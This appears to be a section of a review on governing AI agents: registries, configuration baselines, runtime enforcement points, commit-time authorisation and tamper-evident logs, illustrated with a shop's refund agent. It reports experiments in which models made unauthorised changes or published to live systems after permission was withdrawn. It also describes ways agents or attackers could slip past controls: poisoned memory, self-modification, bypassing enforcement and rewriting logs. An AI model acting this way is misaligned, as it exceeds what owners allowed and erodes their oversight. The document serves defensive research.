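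Shajari tested a prototype for trading agents with a simulated broker, using prepared scenarios with expected results. The prototype blocked actions that the owner had never declared, reduced an agent's authority when its evidence no longer applied, and restored that authority when the evidence applied again. It also gave different authority to agents whose owners had different policies, ignored changes that didn't affect authorisation, and rejected an order approved under an outdated authority.

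This shows that the main rules can work in software. Shajari claims only to have evidence about one implementation in one domain, and says the tests don't fully demonstrate delegation, monitoring of behaviour or the gradual expansion of authority. The more important limitation is that whoever designs a prepared scenario already knows which dependencies matter. A company would have to find them itself, and the tests can't measure how many it would miss.

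### Released baselines

In *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, Quessadda-Vial (2026) adapts a much older practice that software engineers use to track which version of each file went into a release. ACM treats each prompt, tool, model, policy and workflow as a separate item. Every edit to an item creates a new revision and leaves the old one intact. A "release baseline" lists the exact revisions that make up an approved system, and it never changes after publication.

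Correcting the typo in revision 7 of the refund agent's instructions creates revision 8, but the released baseline still refers to revision 7. Revision 8 starts as a draft and must be validated, approved and released, with an explicit decision at each stage, before it can be part of a new baseline. It may later be deprecated and archived, but it can never return to an earlier stage. This keeps the history clear, although a shop that deprecated its 50-euro limit and later wanted it back would apparently need to create a new revision with the same content.

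ACM also works out what else an edit might affect. The software marks the edited item, then the items that depend on it, then the items that depend on those. If m is the current set of marks and P is one pass along the links between items, the software repeats

m_(k+1) = P(m_k)

until a pass changes nothing, so that P(m) = m. A pass can add marks but not remove them, and the number of items is finite, so the process always ends. Quessadda-Vial also proves that the final marks don't depend on the order in which the software visits the items.

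A mark means that someone should evaluate the item again, not that it has failed. Under ACM, an item's eligibility for use depends on its stage, its quality, the evidence for it and its mark, but the company supplies the rule for combining them. A company can therefore use the method to identify what to review, but must decide for itself which changes need approval.

The marks do not depend on the edit's content. Each link has a setting that determines whether a change's effects pass along it, and this setting depends only on the link's type, such as agent to prompt. Correcting a typo and adding a zero to a refund limit in the same prompt therefore produce the same marks. A company could distinguish the two edits in its quality checks, but it would have to write those checks itself.

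Finally, ACM compares what ran with what the company released. It records events during a run, links them to exact revisions, and can replay them to reconstruct what happened. If the refund agent calls an export tool that isn't in the baseline, the record should reveal the difference. But the agent may already have exported the data by then, and the method can't reveal unrecorded calls.

### How Quessadda-Vial tested the baselines

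Quessadda-Vial, who works at PwC, ran 27 scenarios on configurations from LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, three systems for building agents. Some scenarios deliberately included missing dependencies, unauthorised behaviour or a configuration that had drifted from its baseline. All 27 gave the expected results on all three systems.

Quessadda-Vial defined the model, the software and the expected results in the same study. Two scenarios exposed disagreements between the specification and the software, and Quessadda-Vial refined the rules before finishing the evaluation. This is a sensible way to develop a system, but it means the perfect score doesn't come from an independent test. Quessadda-Vial makes the same point and describes the results as evidence that the software conforms to its specification.

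A second experiment measured how far changes spread by making three changes to each of the three systems, five times each. Of the 11 items in a configuration, a model update affected five, and the two smaller changes affected two each. The results were identical on every system and in every repetition. This is reassuring but not surprising, because the software follows fixed rules and the three configurations had equivalent dependencies.

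In a separate comparison on a configuration of 13 items, checking only the direct dependants of a change found six of the nine affected items, whereas ACM found all nine. But Quessadda-Vial built this configuration to include indirect dependencies, so the result doesn't show how common they are in real agents.

Quessadda-Vial also reports that ACM reduced the amount of configuration to inspect by between 61.5% and 84.6%. That left between two and five of 13 elements to check. The percentages don't measure working time, and a reviewer could easily spend longer on one complicated prompt than on ten simple settings.

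The experiments also show that it can be hard to describe an agent fully before it runs. CrewAI determines part of an agent's structure during execution, so the software that translated its configurations into ACM had to supply some of the links itself. If the resulting description is wrong, the baseline will be too. ACM doesn't yet cover MCP or A2A directly, so it has no built-in way to detect that an MCP server has added a tool.

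### The refund agent under each rule

The table applies the rules to the refund agent's four changes. It assumes that the exact-match hash covers the instructions, tools, permissions and model version, that the owner's ceiling for refunds is 50 euros, and that the shop tested the agent on its old model.

| Change | Exact match | Comparison of authority | Released baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone corrects a typo | Needless re-approval | No new approval, unless the tests are tied to the exact wording | New revision and release, with a largely needless review |
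| A manager raises the limit to 500 euros | Detected; the agent stops until approval | The limit stays at 50 euros until the owner raises the ceiling | New revision needs approval, but the marks look the same as for a typo |
| An MCP server adds the export tool | Detected; ordinary refunds stop too | Exports remain forbidden and refunds continue | Missed until someone records the tool or a run reveals it |
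| The supplier replaces the model | Detected if the reported version changes; otherwise missed | If detected, the old tests may stop counting and authority may shrink; otherwise missed | If recorded, the model and its dependants need review; otherwise missed |

Comparing authority works best for the export tool. The owner never declared exports as a permitted action, so acquiring the tool doesn't permit the agent to use it, and customers still get their refunds. This assumes that an enforcement point can recognise an export. That would be much harder if the new tool ran arbitrary code, because the enforcement point would have to determine what each call was about to do.

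None of the rules detects a supplier that replaces the model but reports the old version, so the shop would still need a separate check of which model ran.

The rules could be combined. A hash detects a change with little computation, a comparison of authority helps decide whether the change needs approval, and a baseline records what the company approved. The typo would then trigger an automatic check and a new entry in the history, but a person would have to decide whether to approve it only if it changed the agent's authority. This approach would still depend on someone recording the right dependencies.

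### What should count as part of the agent?

A company has to decide what to include in the hash before it can detect a change, and the proposals differ on this. Zhou leaves out memory and the agent's standing instructions, but Nguyen and Husain check the instructions. Kaptein and colleagues would register an agent again when its prompt changes.

Zhou's choice takes the least work to operate, because the shop can improve the wording of its emails every day without a new certificate. But it also lets someone tell the agent to approve every claim below 50 euros without proof. Although the agent couldn't take any new kind of action, it could pay thousands of refunds that it would previously have refused.

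Including the instructions would catch this edit, but every typo correction would then need a new approval. The shop could reduce the number of approvals by splitting the instructions into two files, one for style and one for refund rules, and requiring approval only for changes to the second. This would help with honest edits. But a language model reads both files as text, so someone could put a refund rule in the style file. An automated check could look for such rules, though it would probably miss some.

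Surapani and colleagues give a reason to include memory as well. They treat system instructions, stored memories, retrieved documents and tool results as content that can influence an action. They also warn that sub-agents may bring their own hidden prompts and separate memories. A hash of the main agent's instructions wouldn't cover those prompts or memories.

Memory is much harder to include because it changes during normal work. If the refund agent stores a note after each conversation, a hash of its entire memory will stop matching after the first customer. But if the hash leaves memory out, it won't detect harmful changes there. A note that a customer prefers French is harmless, but a note saying that refund claims from a certain address never need proof is effectively a new instruction, and an attacker might persuade the agent to store one.

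A company could let the agent store only certain kinds of facts in fixed fields, such as a language or a delivery address, and hash the list of fields instead of their contents. This seems workable for customer service, but it would be too restrictive for an agent meant to learn to do its job better.

ACCA is more flexible. Memory is part of the agent's recorded state, but a change to it matters only if some evidence, policy or permission depends on what changed. The note about French needn't affect anything, while the note about proof should make the agent's test results inapplicable. However, ACCA relies on other software or people to recognise the difference.

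### Agents that rewrite themselves

The choice matters most for agents that modify themselves. Shajari cites Continual Harness, a system that lets an agent refine its own prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory while it works. If the hash covers all of these and must match exactly, the agent loses its approval each time it changes one of them. If the hash leaves them out, the agent can change most of its behaviour while its certificate remains valid.

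Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that learns from simulated trades. The agent keeps the same model but changes its memory, how it routes tasks and how it places orders. It may now trade better, but the earlier evaluation was of the old version. ACCA would therefore work out the agent's authority again rather than carry it over. The owner might let the agent continue to analyse shares and make simulated trades, but require a person to approve real trades until it passes a new evaluation.

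Shajari describes three possible responses to this kind of change, which a company can combine:

- The agent loses selected powers until new evidence is available. The refund agent could draft decisions for a person to approve, but couldn't pay refunds itself.
- The agent keeps only the powers whose evidence still applies. It could continue to read orders if its new skill affected only how it assesses claims.
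- The agent keeps its powers because the earlier evidence explicitly covers this type of change. The shop might have tested the agent with many different sets of customer preferences, for example.

Letting a changed agent keep its powers on the basis of earlier evidence is the most convenient option, but it requires the shop to approve versions that don't exist yet. If each new version is compared only with the previous one, small changes could also add up to a very different agent from the one the shop tested, even if no single change looked important. Comparing each version with the last one the shop tested would be safer.

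Learning can also remove a safeguard without an obvious change in behaviour. Shajari discusses a technique in which a model learns to reproduce behaviour that depended on a specialised harness, and its developers then remove the harness. Suppose the harness blocked refunds above 50 euros and the model learned never to attempt them. Without the harness, the agent might behave exactly the same in every test, but nothing would block a 500-euro refund if an attacker persuaded the model to make one. Shajari therefore argues that learned behaviour can't replace an enforced control where the rules require one.

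These responses work only if the agent cannot edit its own ceiling, policy, test records or enforcement point. ACCA requires this, but Shajari's tests cover replacing a model, not an agent that learns, so they don't check whether an agent could use learning to expand its own authority. ACM is less help because Quessadda-Vial excludes learning, long-term memory and self-modification from its current scope.

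### Who may approve a change?

Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in five layers: the human user, the organisation that operates the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools. Authority starts with people and should only narrow as it passes down. For example, a customer can ask for a refund, but the shop's policy may forbid it. In their scheme, the main agent can propose actions but isn't inherently trusted to make decisions.

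Under this model, the refund agent shouldn't be able to approve its own export tool, and the owner of the MCP server shouldn't be able to approve the tool on the shop's behalf. But the operator is a single layer in the model, and at the shop it includes the customer-service manager, the finance director and the security team, so the model doesn't specify which of them may raise the refund limit.

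ACCA separates the ceiling from effective authority, which offers one way to divide this responsibility. The finance director could set a ceiling of 100 euros and let the manager choose any limit below it. If the manager entered 500 euros, the effective limit would still be at most 100. Only the finance director, or someone else with authority over the ceiling, could raise the limit above 100. The component that stores and publishes the ceiling cannot set it, so maintaining the software doesn't give anyone the right to approve refunds.

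Reducing an agent's authority should usually need less approval than expanding it. Shajari describes an earlier scheme by Zhang and Zhang, Earned Authority, in which the user sets a fixed ceiling and the agent's authority can shrink freely below it. Any change that expands authority in one respect needs specified evidence, even if it reduces authority in another. Under such a scheme, any manager at the shop, or even an automatic monitor, could lower the refund limit in an emergency.

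If a monitor can reduce the agent's authority without new authorisation, an attacker who can trigger the monitor can stop the shop from paying refunds. Shajari suggests considering how serious the behaviour is, whether it persists and whether other sources confirm it. A single odd decision might lead to an investigation, while credible evidence of a serious problem could justify immediate action.

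Automatic expansion has the same weakness as the scores in Kang and Wang's registry, because whoever produces the evidence gains some of the power to approve. A manager who can't raise the ceiling could still commission an easy test that restores the agent's authority all the way up to it.

For important changes, the shop could require approval from more than one person. Shajari notes that an automated system can implement separation of duties, a common control in organisations, as independent approval. The manager might propose a 500-euro limit and the finance director approve it, but neither could do both. This protects against a careless or dishonest individual, but it is slower and won't help if both people approve without understanding the change. A notice that the agent "can now export all customer records" would be much more useful to them than one that a hash no longer matches.

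### Changing the rules and the checkers

A policy change can affect every agent the policy covers. ACCA records the policy version as part of the system's state, so a new version can trigger a recalculation of each agent's authority. This would catch a change that left the refund agent's own files untouched, such as raising the amount above which a person must review a refund. ACM also treats policies as items with their own revisions.

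Departments may need their own rules, but they shouldn't be able to cancel the company's. ACCA combines core governance rules with additions for a field such as trading. The additions may introduce new concepts and refine the core rules where those rules allow it, but they may not silently weaken the core rules. The software checks the combination for violations before activating it and rejects any it finds. Shajari cautions that passing these checks doesn't show that the rules are complete or correct.

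The same principle could apply within the shop. Suppose the company requires a person to approve refunds above 40 euros. The customer-service department could lower the threshold to 30 euros but not raise it to 50. An added rule can also grant permission, so it isn't enough to check that the department has only added rules. For example, a new rule that lets the agent issue gift vouchers might give it another way to pay customers without changing the refund rule. The shop would need to compare what the agent could do before and after the addition.

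Some of the software that checks agents may itself use a language model. ACCA allows AI systems to supply evidence about an agent's behaviour, but doesn't let them grant authority. Shajari adds that a company may need evidence that the evaluator is reliable, and that a more sophisticated evaluator isn't automatically more trustworthy.

A change to an evaluator should therefore prompt a review of the approvals that rely on it. Suppose the shop uses models from the same supplier to run the refund agent and to grade its decisions. If the supplier replaces both, the new agent might give more generous refunds and the new grader might score them more leniently. The scores could stay the same while the shop paid out more money. If the shop kept a set of past claims already graded by people, it could test the grader separately before using its scores to renew the agent's approval.

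## What must be checked and recorded each time the agent acts?

An agent with a valid certificate and an unchanged configuration can still break a rule, because some rules depend on what the agent has already done. Suppose the shop lets its refund agent read orders and send emails. To help a courier find a lost parcel, the agent reads the customer's order history and emails the courier a summary. The shop permits both actions, but together they send personal data outside the company. To judge whether the email is acceptable, the shop needs to know what the agent read first, which the agent's registry entry and certificate don't record.

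### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Kaptein and colleagues call the sequence of steps in a task the agent's path. They define a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent, with registered details such as its owner and purpose. P is the path so far, including the input and output of each step. The proposed next action is s*. Its type and input are known, but its result isn't. Σ is a shared record about all the company's agents, such as which ones have read confidential data. The function returns the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy, though most practical policies return only 0 or 1.

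Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action, so whether an agent may send email doesn't depend on what it has just read. An instruction in the prompt isn't a policy in this sense, because it doesn't evaluate actions.

Kaptein and colleagues also require that the same inputs always produce the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision later. A language model therefore can't serve as the policy function, although its assessment can be one of the recorded steps that the function takes as input.

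Their clearest example is a bank that must keep its advisers, who know about pending deals, apart from its traders. The advisory agent may read deal files and may ask other agents for help. A task could then go as follows:

1. The advisory agent reads a file about a pending takeover, which it has permission to do. The policy engine, the component that evaluates the policies, notes in the shared record that this agent has seen data from the advisory side.
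2. The advisory agent proposes to ask the trading agent for an analysis of the target company's shares. It has permission to delegate work too.
3. Before the request goes out, the engine evaluates the barrier policy. The shared record shows access to one side and the proposed step involves the other, so the policy returns 1 and the engine blocks the request.

An access list could prevent this only by forbidding one of the two actions. Kaptein and colleagues say that the barrier policy can't be evaluated from the agent's own path. That seems too strong here, since the advisory agent read the file itself. The shared record is needed if a different agent read the file and passed on a summary. It also has to be up to date. In the product of Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, many agents acting at once may briefly see different versions of the record, so a violation could be missed.

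Not every policy needs this history. The table sorts the examples that Kaptein and colleagues give.

| Policy | When to check it | What the check uses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a documented owner, purpose and risk class | Once, at registration | Registered details |
| The configuration matches the approved hash | At the start of each task | Registered details |
| The agent runs only during permitted hours | At the start of each task | Registered details and the time |
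| A data-protection check comes before any use of personal data | At each step | Path and proposed action |
| A person approves before a high-risk agent acts externally | At each step | Registered details, path and proposed action |
| Sensitive data doesn't leave the company | At each step | Path, proposed action and shared record |
| No agent crosses an information barrier | At each step | All four inputs |
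| The task stays within a maximum number of steps | At each step | Path |

Checking a policy once saves time, but the result can go out of date. A task that starts a minute before closing time may run for another hour, and an agent that gains a tool halfway through a task has already passed its configuration check.

The engine can keep a few running values, such as the number of steps, the most sensitive data seen so far and whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole path at each step. This is fast but can be too crude. The approval policy that Kaptein and colleagues define checks only whether an approval appears somewhere in the path, so a manager's approval of one email to the courier would also permit every later external action in the same task.

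To combine several policies, the engine calculates

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

which would be the probability of violating at least one policy if the policies were independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, so the engine might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. Two policies about the same email are unlikely to be independent, and Kaptein and colleagues say that current scores measure seriousness and aren't calibrated probabilities. Until someone calibrates them, yes-or-no rules seem easier to defend. Kaptein and colleagues sensibly recommend running a new policy in a mode that only logs its decisions before letting it block anything.

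MI9 (2025) was an early attempt to integrate several runtime controls. According to Kaptein and colleagues, it combines an index of the risk from an agent's autonomy with finite-state machines, which track the stage a task has reached and which steps may follow. MI9 can enforce the order of one agent's steps, but it doesn't connect those checks to the risk across all of a company's agents. Its tests used synthetic scenarios, so they provide little evidence of how it would perform in a company.

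### One refund through an enforcement point

Oswal and Cadeddu describe a working enforcement point that checks every action before it takes effect. They illustrate it with an email, but a 40-euro refund would follow the same route:

1. **Credential.** When the refund agent starts, a helper program running beside it (a "sidecar") obtains a credential that expires within minutes. The identity system issues the credential on the basis of facts that the agent can't choose for itself, such as where it is running and under which account.
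2. **Proposal.** The agent's model decides to refund 40 euros for a particular order.
3. **Request.** The agent asks the enforcement point for permission over an encrypted connection on which both sides prove their identity. The enforcement point uses the identity that the connection proved and ignores any name in the message, so the agent can't pose as a colleague with a higher limit.
4. **Decision.** A policy engine compares the type of action and its details with the shop's rules. If no rule permits the refund, the engine refuses it. It also refuses any action that nobody has defined.
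5. **Stop switch.** During the same request, the enforcement point checks whether an operator has stopped the agent. A stopped agent therefore fails at its next request, without having to wait for its credential to expire.
6. **Record.** The system writes the decision to a log, links the entry to the previous one by a hash, and signs it with a key that never leaves a separate key-management service.

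The permission then goes back to the agent, which makes the payment. But an agent with its own login to the payment system could pay without asking or after a refusal. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish between voluntary compliance, where the agent can skip the check, and enforced compliance, where no action can proceed without it. To enforce the check, the shop would have to keep the payment login away from the agent. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a connector that holds the login and uses it only after obtaining a current permission.

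The stop switch stops the agent from getting new permissions, but it can't undo a payment the agent has already made. The system checks the switch on every request, so it has to respond quickly.

Refusing actions by default doesn't protect privacy either. The policy engine needs the amount of the refund, but it may not need the customer's letter explaining why the parcel never arrived. If someone at the shop configures the system to send the letter as well, no error or warning appears. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore treat what data to send to the policy engine as a separate decision from whether to allow the action.

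### What the checks cost

Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge four drawbacks but don't quantify them. The first is delay, because each action has to wait for a network round trip, a policy evaluation and a write to storage. Signing adds to the delay because each log entry depends on the previous one, so simultaneous requests have to queue and the slowest responses become even slower. The system could return its decision first and sign the entry shortly afterwards, but until the entry is signed, someone could alter it without leaving evidence.

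Every agent also needs its own sidecar, which Oswal and Cadeddu call the largest obstacle to adoption they have encountered. A governed agent takes several times as much code as an equivalent ungoverned one. Most of that code is reusable, so the tenth agent takes much less work than the first, but a company with only one agent may never benefit from the reuse.

The most serious drawback is that a fault in the control system stops every agent that depends on it, because Oswal and Cadeddu would refuse every action until the system recovers. At the shop, customers would wait for refunds that no rule forbids. Letting agents act without checks instead would give an attacker a reason to disable the control system. Kaptein and colleagues agree that refusal is the only acceptable default where regulation requires the controls. A shop with enough staff might still reasonably have a person handle small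 refunds during an outage.

### When permission lapses before the effect

A check can also be correct when the agent makes it but out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose that at 10:00 a manager approves a 400-euro refund for a lost parcel, and the agent confirms that it has permission to pay. At 10:01 the courier finds the parcel and the manager withdraws the approval, but the agent doesn't check again and pays at 10:02. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. Agents are especially prone to it because they may spend minutes planning, calling tools or waiting for other agents between the check and the action.

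An approval can lapse even if nobody withdraws it. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval is still on file, but the claim now needs senior review.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) identifies 17 published security advisories about approvals that didn't cover what an agent product went on to do. In five, the approval still applied after something had changed. OpenClaw, for example, ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. The five also include Cursor's flaw with approved MCP servers. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the product did something broader than or different from what the user had approved, such as transferring a file on another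 machine. The advisories show that the problem occurs in real products, but not how often, and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw.

### What five models did after permission changed

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice when they lose permission. The main experiment used 18 synthetic tasks in which an agent had to read information, prepare a change and write it to a service. The agent had instructions to make the change only while the owner's approval was still valid and the conditions under which it was given still held.

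Partway through a task, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed something the approval depended on. In the first arm, the agent received no signal. In the second, it received a notice of the change along with the result of its preparation. In the third, it had a tool for checking the current status but had to decide whether to use it. Running each task with two different changes gave 36 runs per model in each arm. The table counts the runs in which the model completed the task by making an unauthorised change that nothing blocked.

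| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs with a status check after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

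With the status tool, GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. In the other runs, it found an authorised way to finish nine times and didn't complete the task 25 times. Sonnet 5.5's unauthorised completions fell only from 30 to 22, although it made none when it received a notice. Sonnet's problem therefore seems to have been that it seldom checked, not that it ignored the information it had. A company that gives its agents a status tool shouldn't assume that they will use it.

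The high numbers in the first arm are partly due to the agent's tools. In 22 of the 36 runs, the tools couldn't reveal the change, so any agent that finished the task would have broken the rule. But in the other 14, an ordinary read would have shown the change, and GPT-5.6 Sol still made eight unauthorised completions and Sonnet nine. Notices don't always arrive in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorised completions in the notice arm, the model sent the final change together with the preparation, before it could receive the notice.

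The experiment ran each task only once per condition, and Fable's results are less reliable because Anthropic's cybersecurity filter blocked 107 of its 288 runs. The numbers are better evidence of large differences between models and between signals than of how often agents would make unauthorised changes at work.

Ordinary measures of success can miss unauthorised changes. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, a published test of customer-service agents, and withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the change anyway in every unprotected run. The test's official scorer gave each of these runs full marks because it checked only whether the database ended up in the right state.

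An agent's own action can also invalidate an approval it has received. In a test with LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, all five models put two changes to the same ticket in one message. A person approved both for version 7 of the ticket, but the first change created version 8, so the approval no longer covered the second. LangChain made the second change anyway in all five cases.

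### Checking again as the change takes effect

Notices help, but permission can always lapse after the agent last checks it. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes "commit-time authorisation", in which the service that makes the change checks permission as part of the same indivisible operation. For a refund, the payment service would lock the relevant records, check the approval, make the payment only if the check succeeds, and then release the records. The lock would prevent anyone from withdrawing the approval between the check and the payment.

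The service checks five things:

- the approval is still in force and covers this exact refund;
- the facts behind it still hold, such as the status of the parcel;
- any earlier step that it requires is complete;
- the request has the same order, amount and recipient as the approved refund;
- nobody has cancelled the task or the branch of it that the agent is working on.

All five conditions have to hold for the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a refund when the claim is at version 7. The customer then corrects the claim, which becomes version 8. A second manager approves version 8 but later withdraws that approval, while the first manager's approval is never withdrawn. A check that tests each condition separately could find one approval that is in force and another that refers to version 8, and let the refund through, although neither manager currently approves version 8.

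The careless check passes if each condition is met by some approval, even if no single approval meets them all. The correct check requires at least one approval that meets every condition, so a refund can still proceed when one approval has lapsed but another complete one remains.

Repeating an ordinary check just before the payment isn't enough, because an approval can still be withdrawn after the check. Santos-Grueiro tested several defences on a ticket service with a separate approval service. Checking the ticket's version missed every withdrawn approval, because withdrawing an approval doesn't change the ticket. Checking both services again shortly before the write caught approvals that had already lapsed, but missed those withdrawn between the second check and the write. Only the defence that tied the permission to the write blocked both kinds of approval. Each combination of defence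 and case gave the same result in all 15 runs.

This shows that the mechanism works as specified, but the protected path had no unauthorised changes partly by definition, because the service and the scorer applied the same rule. Santos-Grueiro also verified the main logic with the proof assistant Lean. The proofs cover a model of the system, not the Python services, and assume that every change passes through the check and that the policy lists every relevant fact.

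The check is harder when approvals and payments belong to different systems, because the payment service can't lock the approval database. Instead, the approval service issues a single-use reservation that covers one exact refund and expires after a short time. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same operation that makes the payment. But if the manager withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the refund can still go through until the reservation expires.

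A short reservation limits this risk but may expire before the agent can use it. In one test on a desktop computer with 16 simultaneous workers, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, mostly because of delays in the program making the requests. When each worker had its own process on cloud machines, about 96% finished within 100 milliseconds and at least 99.69% within 300. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, however long the reservation lasted, because the first change made the other reservations out of date.

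The complete process, including both services, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, most of it spent in the services and their storage. Santos-Grueiro's software for selecting an approval added less than one millisecond on average compared with a simpler authoriser that used the same reservations. For a refund, this delay is negligible beside the time the model takes to decide.

An agent can continue its task after an action is refused. In a set of coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro silently withdrew permission to publish to a live system. GPT, Fable and Sonnet published without permission in all 12 runs when the service checked only whether the files were consistent, and in none when it also checked permission. In 11 of the 12 runs with the permission check, they went on to publish to a test system, as their instructions allowed. The shop could similarly tell its agent to send a refused refund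 to a manager, so that the agent doesn't keep trying or look for another way to pay.

### How much should an approval depend on?

Bhadane and colleagues suggest a similar final check for business decisions that may stay open for days. Their system records the facts, rules and authority behind each approval. If any of these changes, the approval lapses permanently, even if the original value later returns. The $4,800 claim would need a new decision after the estimate rose to $7,200, even if a second correction brought the estimate back to $4,800.

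Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 scripted cases that they wrote themselves. In 15, a change made an earlier approval invalid. The system held 14 of the affected actions. The other was valid when the system sent it, but the facts changed before its external effect was complete, so the system had to compensate afterwards. The comparison system missed all 15, but they had deliberately built it never to recheck approvals. They acknowledge that an ordinary policy check immediately before payment could catch many of the same changes, including the rise to $7,200.

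The extra checks also created more work for people. The system sent 14 of the 43 actions to a person, up from 5. One of the 15 harmless cases had to be decided again because the amount had changed, although the new amount was still within the same person's authority.

Making an approval depend on too much has the same drawback as requiring an exact match for a configuration. In a stress test by Bhadane and colleagues, a version that treated every change to a case as relevant made 74 repeat decisions, while one that tracked only the relevant facts made none. Santos-Grueiro's LangChain test had a milder form of the problem because it tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket. A change to a field the agent had never read therefore caused three or four refusals for each model.

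Making an approval depend on too little is more dangerous. If nobody lists the parcel's status as a relevant fact, the final check would pass and the agent could refund a parcel that has since arrived. A shop could make approvals of large refunds depend on the whole claim and approvals of small ones on a few fields, accepting some unnecessary refusals where mistakes cost the most.

### Receipts, certificates and ledgers

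If a customer disputes a refund, the shop needs to show what its agent asked to do and why the system allowed it. An ordinary log may be enough for the shop's own engineers, but an outsider has little reason to trust a record that the shop can edit. Several designs address this with signatures and hashes.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a system that issues a signed receipt for each decision. For each action, AgentBound consults the agent's delegated permissions, the owner's rules, and the receiving service's description of what the action does and whether it is reversible. Each source leads to a verdict of permit, review or deny, and AgentBound applies the strictest one. For example, a refund within the agent's limit could still need a manager's review because the owner's rules require one during a busy season.

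The receipt contains the action, the three verdicts, the final decision and references to the exact versions of the rules. The agent signs it first, and the governance service then signs the whole receipt, including the agent's signature, so neither can later alter its part without invalidating the service's signature. An outsider with the public keys can check both signatures, fetch those versions of the rules and repeat the decision.

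A successful repeat shows that the recorded rules, applied to the recorded facts, lead to the recorded decision, but not that the facts were true. AgentBound creates the receipt after the decision and before the action, so a receipt for a 40-euro refund doesn't prove that the payment system paid 40 euros. Kaul and colleagues describe a benchmark for the system but haven't yet reported results.

In Wang's (2026) *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, each action gets a certificate that software builds up at five points: when it checks whether the action is admissible, opens the record, notes the agent's assumptions, obtains any approval and records the outcome. A refused refund gets a certificate too, so the shop can show that it blocked the payment.

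The most useful addition is Wang's field for recording whether an approval could have stopped the action. Some systems pause before the action takes effect, while others only import a record afterwards. If both are logged as "approved", an auditor can't tell them apart. With this field, the auditor could see, for example, that a manager reviewed a 400-euro refund only after the agent had paid it.

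Wang also measures how many of the expected receipts are present:

completeness = expected receipts found ÷ expected receipts

Across 96 test runs, the average score for evidence completeness was 0.516, so about half the evidence was missing. Wang attributes this to including systems that can observe an agent but not intervene. Wang also reports perfect accuracy in deciding which actions to allow, review or block in the same test. However, the 24 scenarios, which were repeated on four types of system, are undisclosed, so outsiders can't check how hard the decisions were. The completeness score is probably more informative, because it shows how much evidence can be missing even when a system is designed to collect it.

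Zhou's ledger records exchanges between agents. Each entry identifies the agents and their certificates and includes hashes of the input and output, but not their content. Suppose the translation agent sends the refund agent a customer's letter. If the shop later produces the letter, an outsider can hash it and check whether the hash matches the entry. This keeps the customer's data out of the ledger, but the hash is of little use if the shop has deleted the letter. If an attacker plants instructions, investigators could use the entries to find where the harmful text entered the chain of agents.

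The table compares these records with the log in Oswal and Cadeddu's system.

| Record | What an entry covers | Who signs | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oswal and Cadeddu's log | One authorisation decision | The control system, with a separate key for each customer company | The exported entries are authentic, in order and unaltered |
| AgentBound receipt | One decision and the rules behind it | The agent, then the governance service | The recorded rules produce the recorded decision |
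| Proof-Carrying Agent Actions | One action, from proposal to outcome or refusal | Signatures are optional; a hash covers the evidence | The evidence matches its hash, and the approval could or couldn't block the action |
| Zhou's ledger | One exchange between agents | Both parties | A disclosed message matches its entry, and the chain of entries is intact |

Where the log is checked also matters. Oswal and Cadeddu let a customer company export its log and check it with a separate program, without contacting the supplier's systems. If the log could be checked only through the supplier's website, an outsider would have to trust the party whose conduct is in question.

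### Why valid entries don't prove a complete record

Zhou's ledger and Oswal and Cadeddu's log both link their entries in a chain. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters or removes entry 500 of 1,000, the hash in entry 501 no longer matches. But if someone removes the last ten entries, the remaining 990 still form a valid chain. And if the refund agent pays a customer without going through the enforcement point, the payment is never recorded, so the chain has no gap.

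Oswal and Cadeddu admit that an operator who controls both the database and the signing service could also rewrite the whole chain by replacing old entries and signing them again. Anyone who had exported the earlier version could prove that the two versions differ, but someone who sees only the new one would find nothing wrong. The shop's auditor should therefore take copies regularly instead of waiting for a dispute.

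An export needs to show the period it covers and whether it includes every entry from that period. Oswal and Cadeddu initially got this wrong, but they now require the system to mark an export as incomplete if it can't determine whether entries are missing. That is the right default, though even a complete export contains only the entries that reached the log.

Having both parties sign an exchange makes it easier to expose an omission. If the shop leaves the exchange out of its ledger, the parcel company's own copy can be used to show that it happened. But the two companies could agree to hide the exchange, and many actions have no second party with a reason to keep a copy.

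The best way to test whether the log is complete is to compare it with a record that neither the agent nor its control system writes. For refunds, the shop can use its bank statement. If the statement shows 1,003 refunds and the log contains 1,000 permissions, at least three payments need an explanation. The comparison should match amounts and recipients as well as totals, because a missing permission and an unused one would cancel out in the count. Bank statements don't show whether the agent read customer records without permission. To detect that, the customer database would have to keep its own log, controlled by someone who can't also edit the agent's log.

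## Does any law require agents to be registered, or approved again after a change?

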